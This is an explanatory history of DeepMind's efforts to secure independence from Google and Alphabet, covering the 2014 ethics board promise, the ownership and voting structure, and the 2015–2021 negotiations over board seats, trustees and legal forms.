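# DeepMind's attempts at independence and the control of its safety decisions inside Google and Alphabet

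## What is DeepMind, and what does it mean to control an AI lab's safety decisions?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence lab based in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an in-house research group, and named the combined unit Google DeepMind. The unit builds Gemini, the family of AI models now used in Google's search engine and its other large products.

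DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google on condition that an ethics board would oversee its technology. They then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep very powerful AI out of one company's sole control, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Control of the lab's safety decisions matters because DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

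### Why the lab needed a rich owner

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist before 2010. He met Legg at a neuroscience unit of University College London. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the business plan the founders took to British investors: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else." Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and by this account the plan confused the investors.

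Hassabis put DeepMind's entire early funding at only a couple of million dollars, and the founders drew no salaries. Their first serious test was Pong, the 1970s bat-and-ball game, which their program had to learn from just the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months the program lost every game 21–0, and Hassabis began to wonder whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and later whole games, and the same approach eventually led to AlphaGo.

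DeepMind's success made its money problem worse, because larger experiments needed more researchers and far more computing power. *Book review*, a review on the forum LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes the financial pressure. By late 2012, Peter Thiel, an early investor, had declined to invest more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising and, though unenthusiastic, resigned himself to joining Google. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after concluding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy the lab. Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

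Whether DeepMind had to sell is less clear. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent companies, though with difficulty. But the scale of spending since then shows what the founders were worried about. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives capital expenditure of $91.4 billion, mostly on technical infrastructure. That sum covers all of Alphabet's businesses, not just DeepMind. Still, DeepMind's British company had revenue of about £1.33 billion in 2024, so it could not have paid a large share of that amount.

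### Who owns what

The legal entity is DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that trades as Google DeepMind. It is a subsidiary of another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, and ultimately of Alphabet, the American holding company that Google's leaders created in 2015. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both.

Alphabet divides its businesses into Google, which earns nearly all the revenue, and "Other Bets", separate companies such as the driverless-taxi firm Waymo and the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. It reports the work of building frontier models under a third heading, "Alphabet-level activities", and describes it as centralised research that serves the other businesses. A central supplier of models to every Google product has much less room to operate independently of Google than a company in Other Bets does.

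The chief executive answers to Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect, and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet has three classes of stock: Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. At the end of 2025, Page and Brin held 89.3% of the Class B shares. Based on share counts from January 2026, that is about 747 million shares, or about 6% of all Alphabet stock. Those shares carry roughly 7.5 billion of 14.2 billion votes, or 52.7%. Together, Page and Brin can therefore elect every director and defeat any shareholder proposal.

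At the 2026 annual meeting, for example, a shareholder put forward a proposal on the board's oversight of AI. The directors opposed it in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), arguing that the full board already has ultimate responsibility for AI risk and that its committees, including a risk and compliance committee set up in October 2025, cover the details. All ten shareholder proposals on the ballot failed. If Page and Brin voted against the AI proposal, other investors' votes could not have changed the result.

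The table sets out the main dates, with the chief executives who stood above the lab at each point.

| Date | Event | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind | None above the lab |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to an ethics board | Page (Google) |
| October 2015 | Alphabet becomes Google's parent; talks on DeepMind's legal form follow | Page (Alphabet), Pichai (Google) |
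| 2017 | The talks continue; DeepMind starts a research team on AI ethics | Page (Alphabet), Pichai (Google) |
| 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles, public rules for its own use of AI | Page (Alphabet), Pichai (Google) |
| 2021 | Google ends the talks | Pichai (both) |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | Pichai (both) |
| August 2026 | Hassabis hands daily leadership to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai | Pichai (both) |

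### Three decisions, and two ways of having a say in them

Controlling safety at an AI lab mainly means deciding what to train, what to release and to whom, and how much to spend on safety.

In each case, a person can have a say through a formal right or through influence. A formal right is a vote, a veto or a contract term, and it binds people who disagree with its holder. Influence is access to a decision-maker who is willing to listen. It can matter a great deal, and for long periods it may look exactly like a right. The difference shows only when the two people disagree or when the decision-maker leaves the job.

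Deciding to train a model commits computing power and determines which abilities will exist. A formal right over that decision could be a contract clause requiring an outside board's consent for large training runs. Owning the data centres gives a stronger formal right, because the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open. Influence is the ability to persuade the owner that one project deserves the chips more than another. Since August 2026, according to company memos that 9to5Google (2026) quoted, Kavukcuoglu has overseen "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams". This gives Kavukcuoglu real authority over training, but Pichai delegated that authority and can ordinarily take it back.

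A company deciding whether and how to release a model can keep it for internal use, give it to chosen testers, sell access to it, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is practically irreversible. A formal right over release might be a veto for a safety board, or a contract term that bars certain customers or uses. AlphaFold is a good example of influence over release. DeepMind used the system to predict some 200 million protein structures and made them all available for free, although Hassabis thought they would have been hugely valuable as a proprietary asset. In the conversation McDowell published, Hassabis credited Google's executives, who "loved science", and called the decision "an easy discussion".

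There was a discussion, and the lab got what it wanted. That is decent evidence of the lab's influence in the early 2020s, but it is very little evidence of the lab's rights, because nobody at Google seems to have objected. A harder test would be a release that Google wanted badly and the lab's leaders thought unsafe, or the reverse.

How much money and time to give safety work is the least visible of the three decisions. It covers researchers' salaries, computing time for tests, and the weeks that testing adds before a launch. A formal right would be a guaranteed budget, or a fixed share of computing power that managers could not move to other work. Without one, whoever runs safety research has to compete for resources each time with teams that have products to ship. Outsiders can hardly check the outcome, because Alphabet's accounts put research on advanced AI and the building of frontier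 models in the same category.

Job titles are a poor guide to both rights and influence. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle moved power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought it meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab from day to day. These accounts can both be true, since daily management may have changed hands well before August, while the formal reporting line to Pichai grew shorter only then. Hassabis wrote to staff about having time to "help influence what is to come", which is a fairly accurate description of his new position.

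The change of chief executive in the table matters for the same reason. Page ran Google when DeepMind agreed to the sale, and he ran Alphabet until December 2019, when Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. Unlike a contract term, a personal understanding between Hassabis and Page would not have bound Pichai. The reviewer on LessWrong reports that Mallaby's book documents considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai as early as 2017.

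### What the evidence consists of

Neither side has published the 2014 contract or the term sheets (short drafts of a proposed deal's main points) from the later talks. This is a serious gap, because whether a party has a right or only influence often depends on the wording of a clause. Most of what outsiders know about the period up to 2021 comes from press reports, many with unnamed sources, and from Mallaby's book.

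The public documents are most reliable on ownership. Alphabet is legally liable for false statements in its securities filings, so its figures on shares and votes deserve trust. Its description of how well the board oversees AI deserves less trust, because the directors wrote it to persuade shareholders to vote against a proposal. Company web pages go out of date quickly. For example, a page that introduces Google DeepMind as a single team under "our CEO Demis Hassabis" describes the arrangement before August 2026.

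Mallaby is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, he interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also spoke to rivals, academic mentors, business partners and an estranged cofounder. No other published account appears to draw on so much time with Hassabis, and much of the detail about the independence talks depends on Mallaby's.

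That access may bias the book's account in more than one direction, most obviously towards admiration. At a London event in April where the two men shared a stage, Mallaby called Hassabis "the most interesting figure in AI" (Fortune, 2026). The book presents Hassabis's goal as scientific enlightenment, not money or power. Such claims about why he wanted independence call for caution, because he is the main source on his own motives. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a more sceptical review, also notes that Hassabis "cooperated at length" with Mallaby.

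The timing of Mallaby's interviews is a subtler problem. He told The Progress Network, in *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, that he first asked Hassabis for access in 2022, the week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The talks with Google had ended at least a year earlier, so Hassabis was recalling the events of 2014 to 2021 while running a unit of the company he had negotiated against. He had reasons to be tactful about Google and reasons to present himself as principled. The book is more reliable on the 2023 merger, because Mallaby was interviewing Hassabis around the time it happened.

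None of this makes the book unreliable on plain facts such as who proposed what and when. The LessWrong reviewer calls it "a very good history of DeepMind" and finds mostly small errors, such as a wrong name for an Oxford institute. The book also gives credit to Suleyman, showing him as the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board, and the reviewer came away with a higher opinion of him. Mallaby describes the drawbacks of Hassabis's preference for science over engineering. Passages like this deserve extra weight because they reflect badly on the book's main source.

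Mallaby barely explains why DeepMind rejected Musk's bid, and the reviewer found that other accounts conflict over whether Musk or Google promised the lab more autonomy. This leaves it unclear how much independence the founders gave up in 2014 in exchange for Google's computers.

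## What did Google promise in 2014, and what became of the ethics board?

Google never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind, and reported prices vary. Mizroch (2015), in the Wall Street Journal article *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, put it at about $400 million. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, relaying a 2014 profile in MIT Technology Review, gave more than $600 million, and people familiar with the deal later said $650 million. Confusion between pounds and dollars may explain part of the gap, since £400 million was worth roughly $660 million in January 2014.

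Whatever the exact sum, Facebook had offered more. Hassabis owned about 21% of DeepMind, so every extra $100 million from Facebook would have brought him about $21 million. His refusal is good evidence that he wanted something besides money, but weaker evidence that he wanted an ethics board in particular, because he also wanted Google's computers and doubted Zuckerberg's interest in AI.

The rival bid gave the founders some bargaining power, but less than they let on, because DeepMind had no product and almost no revenue. Mallaby describes Suleyman, the founder who pressed hardest for a safety board, bluffing in the negotiations. The bluff seems to have worked, since Google accepted conditions that buyers of small technology companies rarely accept. After the sale, the founders could no longer take the company elsewhere. They could only resign, and Google would keep the technology, so any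 protection meant to last had to be in the contract.

### The terms

The term with the strongest evidence is a ban on military and intelligence uses. According to Mizroch, Google could not allow anyone to use DeepMind's AI work for those purposes. In an essay for Transformer, an AI policy publication, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind quotes Hassabis's similar description of the term: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes."

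This wording is broader than the ban on weapons and surveillance that people often remember. It covers, for example, software that schedules an air force's spare parts, which has a military purpose but is not a weapon. The wording also covers everything "coming out of DeepMind", with no exception for work that Google's engineers later adapted. It is uncertain how closely the contract matched Hassabis's summary. Google was already selling AI to armed forces when Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, put it to Hassabis that the 2014 contract had ruled out military use. Hassabis did not dispute this.

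Hassabis spoke publicly in 2014 about setting up an ethics board inside Google. Suleyman took questions about it in 2015, but neither man explained what the board could do.

The Economist's magazine 1843 published the most detailed account of the ethics board's powers five years after the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The magazine's source for the contract was an unnamed person familiar with the transaction.

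If the account is accurate, Google bought a laboratory whose purpose was to build AGI, and agreed in advance that it would not control the AGI. That would be a major concession, but one that was easy to make in 2014, when most researchers thought AGI was decades away if it was possible at all. Google would get the search improvements and data-centre savings in the meantime.

| Reported term | Evidence | Status |
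|---|---|---|
| Google sets up an ethics and safety board | Hassabis and Suleyman both discussed it in public | Confirmed on the record |
| No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Hassabis, as quoted in Transformer | Confirmed by one party; exact wording unpublished |
| A signed Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | An unnamed person, in 1843's article | Reported from a source |
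| Google cannot take over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally | 1843's article, as summarised by 9to5Google | Reported from a source |
| The board has sole control of any AGI | 1843's article, as summarised by 9to5Google | Reported from a source |
| Who appoints the members | Reports that conflict | Unknown |
| Voting rules, access to information, penalty for a breach | None | Unknown |

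### Eighteen months without a list of members

Outsiders began asking what the board was for within days of the sale. *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, by the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014), pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. Lin and Selinger wondered whether DeepMind's founders had wanted the board as a routine precaution or as a last attempt to prevent human extinction. The sale might equally have had a more ordinary purpose, such as a better search engine.

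These purposes call for very different boards. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Patrick Lin, who ran an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, as saying that an ethics board should "merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook. That kind of board needs clever members and people willing to listen to them, but it doesn't need a veto, whereas a board meant to keep AGI out of its owner's hands needs legal authority over the owner. For years, neither Google nor DeepMind said which kind they had agreed to.

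Suleyman came closest to explaining the ethics board at a machine learning event in London in June 2015. Mizroch reports that Suleyman would not say who was on the board, how its members were chosen, how it would work or what powers it would have. "We will make it public in due course," Suleyman said. Google was building a team of academics, lawyers, economists and philosophers to work on ethics, but only three or four people were focused on the subject at the time, while DeepMind had about 140 researchers.

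Google had been more open about another advisory body, the council it set up in 2014 on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Google published the members' names and opened the meetings to the public, though the council was hardly independent, since Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief legal officer led it. When someone in London asked why the AI board was different, Suleyman replied that he had said the same thing to Larry Page. He added, "I completely agree," and then said, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation".

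Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, had helped make the board a condition of the sale, but eighteen months later he told an audience that he agreed with its critics. He evidently had enough influence to raise the matter with Page, but no power to publish the names of the board's members.

Suleyman also said that day that the debate over existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity) was "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He compared AI to washing machines and tractors, tools whose abilities people limit and direct. He may have been only trying to calm an audience worried by stories about the Terminator. But if he meant it, the founder keenest on the board didn't think its most dramatic purpose, preventing AI from wiping out humanity, was urgent.

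### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk says that Musk, Page, Hassabis, Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Isaacson calls it the board's first and only meeting.

It reached no conclusion, surely in part because Musk and Page, who had been close friends, disagreed about the most basic question before them, whether humans should stay in charge of machines cleverer than they are. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humanity. Page has not publicly given his own account, so the story deserves some caution, but nobody doubts that the two men disagreed strongly. A safety board can survive disagreement about how likely a danger is, but it is much harder for one to function when two of its leading members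 disagree about whether the outcome would be bad.

The board also had nothing to decide. In the summer of 2015, DeepMind's best-known system played old Atari games, and AlphaGo had yet to beat a professional. There was no AGI to control, no dangerous model awaiting release, and no reported proposal for the members to approve or reject, so they could do little but talk about the distant future. Musk's chief of staff at the time, Sam Teller, told Isaacson that Musk came away convinced that Google would do nothing to limit its own power. Teller was speaking years later and for one side of a bitter rivalry, but nothing Google has published about the board contradicts him.

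Four months after the meeting, in December 2015, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that set out to build AGI in competition with Google. Hoffman was among its first backers. This ended Musk's role on the board, because he could hardly review DeepMind's most sensitive research while recruiting scientists to beat it. In a 2016 email later made public through litigation, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

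This must have looked like a betrayal to DeepMind, and it made outside oversight harder to defend inside Google. The founders had argued for letting powerful outsiders look in, and one of the most powerful had done so and then helped to set up a competitor. From Musk's side, the board's failure came first. He thought the board would never restrain Google and concluded that only a rival could. Both readings fit the dates. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, so he wanted a lab of his own before the board disappointed him.

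### The questions from the Guardian

The Guardian asked about the board repeatedly. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit*, the newspaper found that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who the members were or what they discussed, and would not "publicly confirm whether or not it has even officially met".

Suleyman's answers became vaguer over time. Nature World News (2016), a minor outlet relaying a Business Insider report, reported that in 2015 he had wanted to publish the board members' names. He had also played down the board as "one component of the whole apparatus". Asked again in 2016, he no longer talked about publication, and said that the board was concerned with fully general learning systems and that the risks it had been designed for were decades away.

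That answer makes some sense: if the board exists to oversee AGI, and AGI is decades away, its current membership hardly matters. But by the same reasoning, the company could leave the board idle for as long as it liked. The answer also leaves open who was overseeing the systems DeepMind already had.

DeepMind's work with hospitals showed how large that gap was. In 2016 it emerged that the Royal Free Hospital in London had given the lab the personal data of about 1.6 million patients without asking them. An ethics board at an AI company might be expected to catch this kind of harm, which had nothing to do with superintelligence. DeepMind did set up a panel of nine outside experts in February 2016 to review its health work, but the panel was separate from the board Google had promised.

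Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cites the Guardian as saying that the ethics board convened in early 2016. That is months after the gathering at SpaceX, and it contradicts Isaacson's claim that there was only one meeting. The public record does not resolve the discrepancy. Google may have rebuilt the board without Musk, and the new members may have met in private. DeepMind may not have counted the SpaceX meeting as an official one. Or someone may have confused the board with the health panel, which started at about the same time.

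In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research group, DeepMind Ethics & Society. It was separate from the ethics board promised in 2014, though many readers confused the two. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* describes a unit with eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows, which would study topics such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons and publish all its findings. The fellows, whom DeepMind named on its website from the start, included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher and author of a well-known book on superintelligence, and Christiana Figueres, a former head of the United Nations' climate body.

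DeepMind publicized the fellows within two years of refusing to name the members of its ethics board. The fellows would comment on research about AI and society at large, and Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own conduct. The secret board, by contrast, was supposed to have a say over the company's most valuable future asset. Naming its members would have invited journalists to ask each of them what they had approved and whether the board had ever met.

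According to Silicon Republic, Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch asked DeepMind to name the board's members or at least explain the secrecy. DeepMind did neither. Suleyman told Wired that the internal board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem he said was ten to thirty years away. The membership was still secret when 1843 published its account of the board's powers in 2019, and no official list has appeared since. The public's knowledge of the people involved comes from accounts of one afternoon at SpaceX.

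### Could the board have stopped anything?

Even if the strongest version of the story is true, and a signed contract gave the board sole control of any AGI, somebody would still have had to decide when DeepMind had built one. AGI has no agreed definition, and Hassabis's own is demanding. He told Perrigo that he would test whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. A system could fail that test and still write most of a company's software or help someone design a pathogen. Google would keep control of all such systems under a clause that took effect only at AGI.

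Progress in AI also tends to come in steps, with each model somewhat better than the last, so no single release has to be the decisive one. If Google had the right to decide whether Hassabis's test had been met, it could sincerely say "not yet" for years, because by that test it would be correct. For the board to decide instead, it needed to see unreleased models and test results as they came in, which a board that met once, or perhaps a few times, was not doing.

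Legal control of an AGI would have given the board only limited power in practice. A model is a file of numbers that runs on a large number of chips. The board could have held the legal rights to the file, but Google owned the chips, paid for the electricity and employed everyone who knew how the model worked. A board with a veto might have been able to forbid the use of an AGI, but it could not have run one without Google's help, and so could not have put one to better use. This matters because the founders hoped that AGI would serve humanity as a whole, which would have taken more than the power to forbid its use.

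Reports disagree about who appointed the board's members. According to Futurism, 1843's article described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team, not by Google. But Nature World News reports that someone asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to pick the members without oversight, and that he answered that he had put the same point to Page. According to Mizroch, Suleyman was replying to a question about secrecy. Mizroch's account is much closer to the event and is probably right. If so, there is little evidence that Google picked the members.

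Either arrangement had a weakness. If Google chose the board, the company would have been appointing its own judges. If the founders controlled it, they would have been judging their own life's work, as employees whom Google could dismiss. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since before he founded the company, so he was not the natural person to decide that it should stay switched off. Founder control would have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would not have put an independent check on DeepMind. The founders seem to have recognized some of this, because in later talks they discussed a nine-member board with three seats for independent outsiders.

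The people who met at SpaceX had conflicts of interest. Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was meant to restrain. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, and his car company was developing self-driving software. Hoffman was a technology investor who would soon put money into OpenAI. Each knew a great deal about technology and had the standing to argue with Page, which is presumably why they were there. But there is no sign that the board had a rule against members with a stake in a competing lab, though such rules are routine for company directors. That rule would have removed Musk before his involvement in OpenAI did.

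Enforcement was probably the agreement's weakest point, because it depended on who had signed and could therefore sue. If the parties were Google and DeepMind, then after January 2014 Google owned the only other party to the agreement. A company's owner can normally replace its directors, who decide whether the company goes to court, so DeepMind could have sued Google only as long as Google allowed it.

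The founders would have been in a stronger legal position if they had signed in their own names, as sellers of their shares, because Google could not then have cancelled the promise without their consent. Even so, courts usually award compensation for what a breach has cost the person suing, and a founder would lose no money if Google sold a model to an army. A judge can instead order a company to keep its promise, but a founder would have to sue an employer with almost unlimited funds over a document that outsiders had never seen. Secrecy also limited the pressure that journalists, employees and members of parliament could put on Google if it broke the promise, because they didn't know its wording.

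Better legal tools were available. DeepMind could have placed its most sensitive intellectual property in a separate company or trust that Google did not own, and licensed it to Google on conditions. Or the founders could have insisted on a "golden share", which an outside body can hold and use to veto a few listed decisions. Governments have used such shares to keep some control over defence firms they privatised. Either arrangement would have given a legal right to someone Google did not employ, though Google might not have bought the company on those terms.

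The founders were the people best able to complain about a broken promise, but complaining would have meant a public fight with the company that funded their research. Musk left to start a rival, and Suleyman kept saying he agreed with the critics. In 2025, when Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised by giving up the military ban, Hassabis answered, "No, I don't think so."

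## How did DeepMind try to win independence between 2015 and 2021?

The creation of Alphabet in 2015 gave DeepMind a possible way out of Google, because it could join the smaller companies in Other Bets, which had their own chief executives. The talks that followed, code-named Project Mario inside the lab, ran for about six years and produced at least four plans. These differed in how far they would separate DeepMind from Google and in who would fund DeepMind.

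Two journalists have written the fullest accounts. Mallaby's, which the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026, draws on his interviews with Hassabis. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*, relies more on former employees and on unnamed people who knew the terms. She also broke the news in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the talks had ended. Both accounts include a nine-seat board, a nonprofit legal form and an offer of billions of dollars from Google, but they order some of these differently.

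### A company of its own inside Alphabet

According to Olson, Google's leaders themselves offered to turn DeepMind from a division of Google into an Alphabet company with its own profit and loss statement, more than two years after buying the lab.

Hassabis would then have reported to Page, who had championed the purchase, and Pichai, at Google, would have had no direct authority over the lab. Google's product managers would have had to ask DeepMind for help as one company asks another, and presumably pay for it. But Alphabet would still have owned the lab, so a later Alphabet chief executive could have tried to take back whatever Page had granted.

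Separate accounts also meant that DeepMind needed its own income. Suleyman set up a division called Applied to look for commercial uses in health care, energy and robotics. Awkwardly, DeepMind's best customer was Google, the company it wanted to leave. Another team of about twenty people, DeepMind for Google, worked on YouTube's recommendations and on the targeting of Google's advertisements. A person familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half the money these improvements brought in.

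The founders also had different ideas about what would make AGI safe. Hassabis planned to stop improving DeepMind's models as they approached AGI and to call in the world's best scientists to work out how to control them. He mentioned the mathematician Terence Tao and compared the idea to assembling the Avengers. Suleyman thought this relied too much on theory, and that AI would be safe only if people governed it properly. A board mattered to both plans. Someone would have had to order Hassabis's pause, and the owner would have had to accept it while competitors carried on.

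### Nine votes

Mallaby describes a "3-3-3" board for the new company, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Olson names Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for the lab and Page, Brin and Pichai for the owner, and says the independents would have had commercial experience. The board would have run the company by majority vote. Olson places it later in the talks than Mallaby does, and her job titles are slightly inconsistent. She describes Page as head of Alphabet and Pichai as still Google's head of products, but Pichai was running Google by the time Alphabet existed. Still, both accounts give the board the same make-up, which is good evidence that the proposal was real.

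Assuming the nine directors had equal votes and five votes carried a motion, the independents would have settled any disagreement between the founders and Alphabet in which each side voted together.

| Independents siding with DeepMind | Votes for DeepMind | Votes for Alphabet | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | Alphabet |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Alphabet |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | DeepMind |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | DeepMind |

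No group of three could win or block a vote alone, and either side needed two of the three independents to get a majority. This was a large improvement for the founders. If Alphabet wanted to release a model that they considered unsafe, they could only argue against it as employees of Google, whereas on this board they could have stopped the release by persuading two of the independents.

Much depended on the choice of the three independent directors, because a slight lean among them would have become a larger advantage in the votes. Suppose that each has the same probability, p, of siding with DeepMind in a dispute, and that they decide separately. DeepMind wins if at least two side with it, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. That is 50% if p is 0.5, about 65% if p is 0.6, and about 35% if p is 0.4.

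The founders would also have had to vote together. If one of them had sided with Alphabet, it would have started with four votes and needed only one independent, while the other two founders would have needed all three. Such a split was a realistic possibility, because Hassabis and Suleyman often disagreed, and Suleyman later left DeepMind for a job at Google. The agreement would have had to settle who filled a founder's seat if one left.

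The power to appoint and remove board members matters more than the number of votes each side has. If Alphabet chose the independents, it could expect to start most disputes with six votes. If each side could block the other's candidates, the three independent seats might stay empty, leaving a board of six that could tie. A tied motion fails, which favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

Alphabet's power to remove directors was a bigger problem. British law lets a company's shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority vote, and with three-quarters of the votes they can rewrite the company's articles, its internal constitution. Alphabet would have been the only shareholder, or almost the only one. Unless an outsider held a golden share that covered appointments, Alphabet could have lost a vote and begun replacing the directors the next day. That would have broken a promise,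 and perhaps a contract, so the founders would again have been relying on Alphabet to keep its promise.

The directors would also have depended on Alphabet for money and computers. A 5–4 vote to delay a model for six months of testing would have carried less weight if the losing side set the next year's budget. And the board would have governed only DeepMind, so it could not have stopped Google's own AI researchers at Google Brain from building and releasing a similar system.

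Mallaby reports that the talks with Page produced a term sheet in 2016, and that Pichai objected in November of that year. Olson describes the same reversal without giving a date, writing that Google's leaders told the founders DeepMind would not become an Alphabet company after all. The founders had cultivated Page, who still outranked Pichai as the group's most powerful executive, but this was not enough to win DeepMind's independence.

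### The plan to walk away

The founders' next idea was to become independent without Alphabet's permission, or at least to be able to threaten to do so. According to Mallaby, they sought $5 billion from outside backers, and Reid Hoffman, who had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX, committed $1 billion.

The new organisation would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities and clubs commonly use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Because the company has no shares, nobody can buy it by buying shares or demand a dividend as a shareholder.

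This would have been a much bigger change than a move within Alphabet, because the lab would no longer have had an owner. The founders would still have had to decide who the members were, since members normally elect and dismiss the directors, much as shareholders do. If the founders themselves had been the members, a handful of people would have controlled the lab with no one above them. The legal form also doesn't oblige a company to serve the public, so the founders would have had to write that purpose into the articles and make it hard to change.

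Independence would have been difficult to fund. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, around $660 million, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of a report by The Verge. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The lab was smaller and cost less to run when the founders were looking for backers, but an independent DeepMind would also have lost whatever Google paid it for work on its products, and would have had to rent or buy computers.

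DeepMind's founders had one large commitment and still needed four more of the same size, and pledges can also fall short. OpenAI's backers, including Hoffman, had promised it $1 billion. Olson cites a TechCrunch analysis of OpenAI's tax filings, which found that it had collected only a little more than $130 million over several years.

Unless Google agreed to sell DeepMind's technology, the founders would also have had to start again with whichever researchers left with them. They had some chance of succeeding because only a few dozen people in the field knew how to do the work, so their threat to leave was fairly credible.

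Accounts of Hoffman's role conflict. Mallaby writes that he promised a fortune to help DeepMind leave, but Olson writes that he advised the founders to stay. In her account, Hoffman had seen the lawyers' sketches of the new company and told Hassabis and Suleyman that Google's interests were different from theirs. They had spent hundreds of hours on the plan without knowing whether Google would agree, and he did not think they needed a nonprofit to make AI safe. The two accounts may describe different years. Mallaby places the pledge after Pichai's objection in 2016, while Olson recounts the advice alongside events of 2019. By then, a sympathetic investor could well have concluded that the effort was hopeless.

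Hassabis and Suleyman hired investment bankers to plan the separation and two London law firms to draft the structure. They also consulted a leading British specialist in commercial disputes who had worked for Shell and Vodafone.

### Scotland, June 2017

The founders took up a compromise instead of leaving. As Mallaby describes it, Pichai's plan would split DeepMind, moving its research into an independent organisation and its applied work into Google.

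The founders called the independent part a global interest company, a legal form that did not exist. They meant a company bound to a public-interest charter instead of to shareholders. Speaking to Hendrix in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), Olson compared it to a non-governmental organisation or a United Nations body. The company would have given Alphabet an exclusive licence to use its inventions to improve Google's search engine. Most of its money and staff would have gone to areas such as drug discovery, health care and climate change.

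According to Olson, a second body, a board of six trustees, would have overseen the mission. The trustees would have been entirely independent of both companies, and their names and decisions would have been public. The founders approached prominent people to serve. Olson mentioned Barack Obama and Al Gore to Hendrix, along with people connected with the United Nations and various universities, and her book adds a former head of the CIA. Some of those approached agreed.

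The trustees would have been almost the reverse of the secret ethics board of 2014, because their decisions would have been public. Journalists and governments could have seen when they objected to something. It is less clear what would have followed an objection, since that would have depended on whether the trustees could veto a release or only publish their disapproval. The six trustees could also have split three to three. A former president would have brought prestige but would also have been very busy.

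The licence would have been as important as the trustees. If DeepMind had owned its technology and Google had only had permission to use it, DeepMind could have refused uses that the licence did not cover. Under the existing arrangement, Google could use the technology for anything the 2014 agreements did not forbid. But the strength of DeepMind's control would have depended heavily on how the contract divided research from applied work. AlphaGo was a research project that Google could also use to promote its software. A language model is even harder to classify, because it can both answer scientific questions and write advertisements.

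Under the split, much of the Applied division Suleyman had built would have gone to Google, while the research he wanted outsiders to oversee would have become independent.

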